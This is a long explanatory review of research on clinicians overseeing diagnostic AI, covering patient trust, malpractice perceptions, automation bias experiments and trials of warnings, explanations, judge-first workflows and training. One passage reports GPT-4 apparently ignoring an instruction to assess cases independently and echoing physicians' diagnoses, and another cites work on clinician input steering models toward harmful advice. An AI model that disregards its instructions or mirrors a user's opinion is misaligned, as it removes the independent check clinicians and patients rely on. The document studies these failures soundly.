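In the survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, women who had previously had an abnormal mammogram were more inclined than other women to agree to further tests when the AI and the radiologist differed. Their odds of agreeing were about 4 times higher if the radiologist recommended the tests and 11 times higher if the AI did. Both estimates are very imprecise (the second could be anywhere from 2.5 to 46), so they don't show that the AI's recommendation influenced these women more than the radiologist's.

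### Explaining the disagreement

In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a single-centre survey, 90.5% of patients said that physicians who disagree with the AI should fully explain their reasons.

Explaining why an AI result conflicts with the radiologist's may prevent much of the loss of trust. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* summarises an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues with 600 women who were having routine mammograms in Milan. Each woman read one of four imaginary reports. When the report showed a conflict between the AI and the radiologist without explaining it, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale. The share of women who would seek a second opinion rose from 8.7% to 50%, and the share who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%.

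Another group saw the conflicting result with a note that put it in context. Only 25.3% felt anxious, and they kept most of their trust in the radiologist. The women were screening patients with an average age of 55, which makes them more relevant than a general online panel, but the results they read about were not their own. A note might do less to calm a woman whose own scan the AI had flagged. It could also wrongly reassure her if the AI was right.

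### Pressure to agree with the AI

Patients say they want a doctor who thinks independently, but Madanay's participants thought less of doctors who recommended less testing than the AI. Most patients don't seem to mind when a doctor recommends more testing, as a radiologist does after finding a cancer that the AI missed. This difference could matter for safety, because patients may think less of a radiologist who correctly recommends less testing when the AI flags a harmless nodule as suspicious.

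Madanay suggests that clinicians may feel they have to agree with the AI, or recommend more testing than it does, to avoid negative reactions from patients and possible legal consequences. This could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

Experiments on malpractice suggest that the legal worry is reasonable. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. An independent first reading therefore seems to partly protect a doctor who overrules the AI, though some of the benefit may come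 from reading the scan twice, whatever the order.

Jurors in that study knew that the AI was right, which made any doctor who disagreed with it look bad. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a less one-sided case. An AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

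Tacconelli and colleagues compare doctors who accepted an AI recommendation with doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give standard care seemed less reasonable than accepting it, while accepting and rejecting non-standard advice seemed about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rejecting the advice from the effect of the treatment.

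Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of following the AI from the effect of the dose itself. In a sample of 1,202 US adults, participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended the other dose. For the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. German adults and German physicians also rated the doctor lower for going against the AI, but the difference was not always statistically significant. So even a doctor who sticks to standard care may look somewhat less reasonable if an AI recommended something else.

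The idea that these reactions make doctors defer to AI is still an inference, because the participants judged imaginary doctors and none of these experiments measured whether real doctors change their decisions because they expect disapproval or a lawsuit. Doctors may not know how patients react, or may care more about getting the diagnosis right. Patients' reactions in a clinic could also be weaker than in a scenario, because they may trust a doctor they have known for years even when an AI disagrees, or stronger, because they have a real cancer to fear. Many patients will never learn that there was a disagreement. Madanay's participants saw both readings side by side, but a hospital could send patients only the radiologist's conclusion. That would spare its radiologists this pressure, but it would deny patients the openness that most say they want.

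## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Patients trust a diagnosis more when the doctor judges the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. But their care is safer only if the doctor corrects enough of the AI's mistakes to outweigh any correct answers the doctor overrules.

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases (another invented figure), the earlier formula for the share of wrong decisions that reach patients becomes

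0.10 × (1 − *c*) + 0.90 × *w*

Again, *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the clinician corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. With *c* at 50% and *w* at 2%, the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. With *c* at 20% and *w* at 5%, it rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Correct outputs outnumber errors by nine to one in this example, so for each percentage point of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes, they must correct nine percentage points of the errors to break even. That means correcting 18% of the errors if *w* is 2%, and 45% if *w* is 5%. A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. If it were wrong in only 2% of cases, a clinician who wrongly changed 2% of its correct outputs would have to correct 98% of its errors to break even.

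The formula counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who prevents some missed cancers but causes a few unnecessary scans could be worth having even if the total number of mistakes rises.

Review improves only if clinicians get better at judging when to trust the AI. Telling them to be more sceptical isn't enough, because a clinician who doubts everything will correct more errors but also change more correct outputs.

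### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known test of automation bias in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product.

According to Sánchez, the suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

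| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when it was incorrect.

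The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could control how often the suggestions were wrong. They chose 30% of the test cases, a far higher error rate than that of the systems hospitals use. The radiologists also knew that no patient would be harmed. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in routine screening. The effect in a clinic could be smaller, because real patients depend on the result, or larger, because radiologists who rarely see the AI fail have less reason to suspect it.

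Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes another limitation: the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

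In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, where a human check was most needed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With AI, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

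Automation bias may partly be a general tendency to accept advice, whoever gives it, when the answer is uncertain. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Physicians trained in AI can also be misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate LLM output critically.

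Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

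| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both groups had access to AI, so the 14-point loss is the difference between access to partly wrong advice and access to unaltered advice. The newsletter AI-Rx calls the group with flawed advice "the AI-assisted group" and attributes the loss to "AI exposure". This suggests that these physicians would have done better without AI, but the trial can't show that because it had no group without AI.

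The advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so the average also understates the loss in those three. If the whole loss came from them, physicians scored between 23 and 28 points lower on those cases, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in roughly 62% of them.

That is much better than the inexperienced radiologists did when given a wrong suggestion. But physicians in this trial chose whether to consult the AI, so some may never have read the wrong advice. The two tasks were also very different, and the training may have helped.

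AI-Rx concludes from the result that automation bias "isn't an education problem". But as Sánchez explains, the trial had no untrained physicians to compare with, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the loss, but it cannot show whether the training reduced it. The researchers' protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states the aim of measuring automation bias and is dated 28 May, about three weeks before the trial began.

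### How far experience protects

Experience helped in the mammogram experiment, but even very experienced radiologists made many more mistakes when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much sharper divide among 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists).

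The residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk that either fitted the case or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The survey had two versions, so every case appeared with a right estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others. The table shows how often residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

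| Residents | With a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5, after a breast-imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Junior residents did especially badly when the AI gave a falsely low risk estimate for a cancer. They recommended the right next step for only 48% of these cancers, compared with 92% of those with a correct estimate.

Even when residents put the report's findings in the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they chose the next step implied by that estimate in 19.4% of these cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees may be handing responsibility for the decision to the AI, but they did not measure the residents' reasons.

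Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The most likely reason is that the residents had an easier task. They read descriptions of the findings, so a large error in the estimate would visibly contradict the text, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The result is also imprecise, because each group had only 10 residents. The study can't show whether more years of training or a breast-imaging rotation helped, because the senior residents had both.

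*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted the AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. In five of ten studies, experts also agreed with the AI's recommendations less often, while the other five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

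This caution is a disadvantage when the AI is right. Six studies found that AI improved non-experts' performance more than experts', two found the reverse, and nine found that both benefited about equally. Jackson and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how good clinicians are compared with the AI. A specialist who is more accurate than the AI gains little from its advice and can do worse by following it, whereas a less accurate junior doctor gains from accepting most of it. In the formula's terms, experts probably correct more of the AI's errors, but they may also change more of its correct outputs.

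### Whether trust follows correctness

A clinician can distrust an AI's recommendation and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians to judge 21 short fictional cases in a row. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11.

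For each case, participants did the following:

1. They accepted or rejected the recommendation.
2. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score.
3. They learned whether the recommendation was correct, and gained 10 points for a right decision or lost 10 for a wrong one.

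Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, even though they did not yet know which were which. The difference was 0.77 points on the trust score, after adjustment for differences between participants and cases. However, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

The fifth case shows that people can accept an AI's recommendation even when their trust in it has fallen. The first four recommendations were correct, and by the fourth the average trust score had reached 5.38 in one of the two sets of cases. The fifth recommendation was wrong, and the score fell to 3.56 before participants received any feedback on it. In the other set, the score for the fifth case was 3.54. Many participants had evidently noticed a problem, but 28 of the 68 still accepted the recommendation.

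Participants accepted correct recommendations about 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Overall, 66% of their decisions were right, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not reliably enough to serve as a safety check.

Feedback after every case did not obviously help participants catch errors either. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw, and 50% of wrong recommendations across all the cases. Feedback may still have helped, because the later errors may have been harder to spot.

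Choudhury and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, and it has several weaknesses:

- Most participants were nurses, who often use decision support but usually don't make the diagnosis.
- An online panel recruited the participants, and nobody verified their professional licences.
- The researchers did not randomise which cases had wrong recommendations, so differences between the cases could explain part of the difference in trust.
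- One group had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 decisions that people failed to record in time as rejections. Without those decisions, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of correct ones.

Specialists may accept far less AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement, although they followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

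Clinicians' trust also depends on factors unrelated to whether a particular output is right. In a review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians' existing attitudes affected how readily they accepted an AI's recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians who doubted AI accepted advice more often when told it came from a human. Less confident clinicians were more likely to abandon their own answer when the AI disagreed. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often increased trust, but in some studies they increased trust in wrong advice too.

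Jackson and colleagues argue that clinicians' trust in AI is fairly well calibrated across groups but poorly calibrated across cases. The most experienced clinicians, who usually have the least to gain from AI, tend to trust it least. But individual clinicians often can't tell which recommendations deserve their trust, which a reviewer must be able to do.

Clinicians' trust in AI also varies with how ill the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians who worked mainly in intensive care and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for deteriorating ward patients, 44% for critically ill patients, and 44% for emergency patients whose problem was still unclear.

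Patients in the Pew survey likewise wanted more human review as the stakes rose. For clinicians, lower trust when a patient is very ill might lead them to check the AI more carefully when a mistake would do the most harm. But this lower trust would be well calibrated only if the AI were also less accurate for those patients. Otherwise, clinicians would reject more correct advice when it could help most. The clinician survey asked about trust in general, and 61% of the clinicians had never used AI in their practice, so their answers may not predict how they would respond to a real recommendation.

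In the same survey, 79% of the clinicians agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. Most were therefore aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone doesn't prevent it.

### Whether a clinician improves on the AI alone

Applying the formula to some of these results gives a rough test of how well human review works. The table shows what share of final decisions would be wrong if the AI erred in 10% of cases, based on how often people correctly handled its right and wrong outputs.

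| Reviewers | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Junior residents (Dusunceli Atman) | 45% | 23% | 26% |
| Senior residents (Dusunceli Atman) | 89% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury) | 50% | 16% | 20% |

Only the senior residents would have a lower error rate than the AI's 10%, and only by half a percentage point, even though they corrected almost nine in ten of its errors. In every row, most of the wrong decisions come from changes to correct outputs. Experiments on automation bias focus on the errors that clinicians miss, but when an AI is usually right, unnecessary changes can matter more.

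The calculated error rates are too pessimistic to apply directly to a hospital. A radiologist who chooses a neighbouring BI-RADS category counts as having changed a correct output, although the patient's care might be the same. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, rejecting a recommendation didn't necessarily lead to a worse choice, or to the right choice if the recommendation was wrong. Clinicians would probably also reject fewer outputs from an AI that was right 90% of the time than from one that was wrong half the time, though they might then catch fewer errors.

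The experiments also put clinicians in different roles. Only Choudhury and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a finished recommendation, which is close to AI with clinician review. The radiologists and residents saw the AI's output but made their own decisions, as a doctor assisted by AI would.

A well-known trial from 2024 compared doctors with the AI directly, and the AI did better. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave difficult written cases to 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine. Half could use conventional resources, and the other half could also use GPT-4, a leading LLM at the time. Sánchez gives the results:

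- Physicians without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%.
- Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%. The adjusted difference of 2 points could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.
- GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%.

The physicians with GPT-4 would therefore have scored higher if they had handed in its answers unchanged. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. The cases also gave GPT-4 all the relevant facts in writing, which a doctor with a real patient would first have to collect.

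Sánchez offers another explanation, also untested. Doctors can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but to check a full diagnosis they have to redo much of the reasoning. They may therefore struggle to recognise when a more accurate system is right, and so gain little from its accuracy.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of AI support for open-ended diagnosis, but later trials have had more favourable results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites more recent evidence that the benefit may depend on training in AI or on a workflow designed for collaboration, not just on access to a model.

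In their own experiment, thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

After adjustment, the doctors' list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first diagnosis was right in 57% of consultations with AI and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with AI took about 11% longer.

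The benefit may have been larger than in the 2024 trial because the doctors without AI could not look anything up. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but not significantly better than the AI alone, so the experiment does not show that they improved on the AI.

The experiment is especially useful for measuring automation bias because the AI produced a diagnosis in every consultation, including those where the doctor couldn't see it. When the AI was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI was wrong and its suggestion was hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched the error in 19 of 47 (40%). The same features of a case often misled both the doctor and the AI. Only the difference between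 the two rates can be due to seeing the suggestion. After adjustment, that difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

These matching mistakes are a problem for oversight even without automation bias. A doctor who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI will not catch them by reading the case independently.

The published counts also allow a comparison with consultations in which the AI was right, assuming it was right whenever the researchers did not classify it as wrong. In those consultations, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion about 82% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 64% when it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 points when the AI was right, compared with about 16 points, before adjustment, when it was wrong. There is little sign that the doctors could tell correct suggestions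 from wrong ones, and they benefited because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

The AI helped most with the hardest cases. In the hardest quarter, it raised the share of consultations with a right diagnosis on the list by 43.9 percentage points, whereas in the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 points worse with it. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that doctors without AI often got wrong, and each case had only about three consultations without AI. Some cases would have landed in the hardest quarter by chance, and doctors with AI would have seemed to do much better on them even if the AI had no effect.

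## Trials of ways to make clinicians' review more reliable

Clinicians who review an AI's output often can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Researchers have tried flagging doubtful recommendations, explaining the AI's reasoning, hiding its output until the clinician has judged the case, and training clinicians to question it.

A remedy helps only if clinicians reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, so making them warier in general isn't enough.

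### Warnings and confidence signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested a warning system with 72 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

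The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- A percentage and a traffic light that rated the particular recommendation.

Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average score set the colour of the light. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% and the scores were 95%, 85% and 45%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

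Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders didn't know which group each physician was in. The score depended heavily on the final diagnosis, which earned up to 18 points, while each plausible alternative earned 1 point, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026).

The cues therefore probably help, but the benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, errors planted in half of the cases lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If such errors lowered scores as much with the newer model, the cues made up for about half of the loss.

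The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't measure how many planted errors the physicians caught. If the cues made no difference when the advice was good, physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with bad advice. They gained more if the cues also made them doubt good advice, and less if the cues helped them accept it.

The average could also hide harm from wrong signals, such as a green light on a bad recommendation or a red light on a good one. The registered plan includes comparing the effect across signals, which could help reveal such harm.

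Wrong signals may be more common in a clinic than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so another LLM that read the case had a good chance of detecting that the recommendation didn't fit. When a misleading case causes an LLM to make a mistake, the models that check its answer may make the same mistake. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model the physicians were consulting, and it may be especially poor at detecting its own mistakes.

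The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, because every physician in the treated group saw both. Other research suggests that each could make clinicians less careful in some circumstances. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, seeing the AI's level of certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when that level was high. In another, telling clinicians how well the AI performed increased their trust in it, so a benchmark score of 95% might make physicians less cautious.

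### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check the AI's reasons instead of relying on a rating. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases with the help of an AI, which the researchers had sometimes made biased. Some clinicians also saw image explanations of the AI's output. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate, and Jackson and colleagues count the study among those in which explanations had no effect on performance.

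One possible reason is that an image explanation typically highlights the area that influenced the AI most. A clinician can use it to notice that the AI relied on the wrong area, but it helps much less if the AI misinterpreted the right one.

The wider evidence is mixed. Of 13 studies in the review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often, but in three, they made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Explanations of a decision about a particular patient worked better than general information about how the model works.

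LLMs can explain a diagnosis in ordinary language, which should be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. Some radiologists worked without an LLM, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

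| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM, in points | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Accuracy for the five-diagnosis format counts only the first diagnosis listed. The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

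Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they followed the LLM's wrong diagnoses as often as radiologists who saw hardly any explanation (last column). That finding doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors.

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

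The list of five diagnoses seems to have discouraged scrutiny. Radiologists who saw one usually accepted the top entry even when it was wrong, which is surprising because doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people are less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. However, the rates in the last column are rough because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases.

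GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the radiologist groups, so their review did not improve on its accuracy, even with the most successful format.

### Judging first and seeing the AI second

Patients trust a doctor more when the doctor judges the case before consulting a diagnostic AI. This order should also reduce automation bias, because the AI can't influence a judgement the doctor has already recorded, and any disagreement is obvious.

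*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI results to veterinary radiologists. The 19 participants looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. Others had to record a provisional answer first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's results.

Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's results agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. Judging first therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so relying on it less also held back their accuracy. But those who saw its results from the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they followed its mistakes too. Judging first made little difference for critical or life-threatening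 findings, where the radiologists may have looked more carefully anyway.

Radiologists spent a similar amount of time on each X-ray whether they judged it before or after seeing the AI's advice. But when they disagreed with the AI, those who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. This could defeat one purpose of judging first, because disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else.

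Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with the physician's. The average scores were:

- 75% for physicians using ordinary reference sources, before they saw the AI's assessment.
- 82% for the same physicians after they saw it.
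- 85% for physicians who saw the AI's assessment first.
- 87% for the AI alone.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment.

Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI came first, a difference that could also be due to chance. Six physicians in the judge-first group did not follow the instructions in every case, for example by leaving out their own answers. Excluding these six, judging first took 92 seconds longer, a statistically significant difference. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 such patients a day would need about half an hour more.

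Other research also supports showing clinicians the AI's recommendation first. The only study of reading order in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones helped little.

These results don't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer when that answer is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers, and their AI scored higher than unaided physicians, so whichever order made physicians agree with it more would usually raise their scores. With a less accurate AI, the same order could lower them. Before choosing an order, a hospital therefore needs to know how the AI compares with its own doctors on the cases the AI will handle.

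Doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer when an AI disagrees. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with an LLM. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (51.0% to 78.4%). When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they switched 64.3% of the time. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM, because it corrected more mistakes than it caused.

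Having doctors judge first creates another problem if their answer is then given to the AI, because it can influence the AI's analysis. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 29 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it assessed the same cases without seeing a physician's answer.

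An AI that repeats the doctor's opinion can't provide an independent check, and its agreement could make a mistaken doctor more confident. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its title indicates that a clinician's input can make an LLM's advice better or worse. Software could avoid this by having the AI assess the case without the doctor's answer and hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

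### Training in AI

Training is meant to teach clinicians what an AI does badly, so that they know when to check it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, enrolled 60 physicians, all of whom had received training in AI. The trial is sometimes cited as evidence that such training works. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, says the training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. It also says that *Nature Health* has published the study.

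After the training, the researchers randomly assigned the physicians to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time per case.

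Both groups had the training, so the trial measures only what access to GPT-4o adds for trained physicians. Qazi nevertheless attributes the 27.5 points to the training in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the summary of a talk.

Training may not explain why this gain was larger than the 2-point gain in Goh and colleagues' trial, which did not require training. The US physicians in that trial scored 74% without an LLM, so they had much less room to improve than the physicians in Pakistan, who scored 43%. The trial in Pakistan also used a newer model.

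Even with training, physicians who used GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone (5.5 to 17.5). But they did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi told LUMS involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Patients who ask for a human in the loop hope for this kind of correction.

Trained physicians can still be misled because they may know that LLMs invent facts without knowing which answer is wrong. A wrong diagnosis can come with the same fluent and plausible reasoning as a right one. To find the mistake, a physician has to redo much of the reasoning, which will seem like wasted effort if the LLM is usually right.

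About 70% of the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial consulted ChatGPT voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician, so training had evidently not discouraged most of them from using it. The studies in Jackson and colleagues' review give little reason to expect much from training alone. In one, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. In two others, knowledge of AI either made no difference to clinicians' performance or was associated with worse performance.

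### Rare errors, fatigue and real patients

Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial contained errors, so the physicians had more reason to be suspicious than they would have with an accurate AI.

A warning is also less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a hypothetical light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. As wrong recommendations become rarer, a larger share of the red lights are false alarms. The same is true of any imperfect warning.

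| | Half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong | 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong recommendations | 400 | 16 |
| Red lights on right recommendations | 50 | 98 |
| Share of red lights that are false alarms | 11% | 86% |

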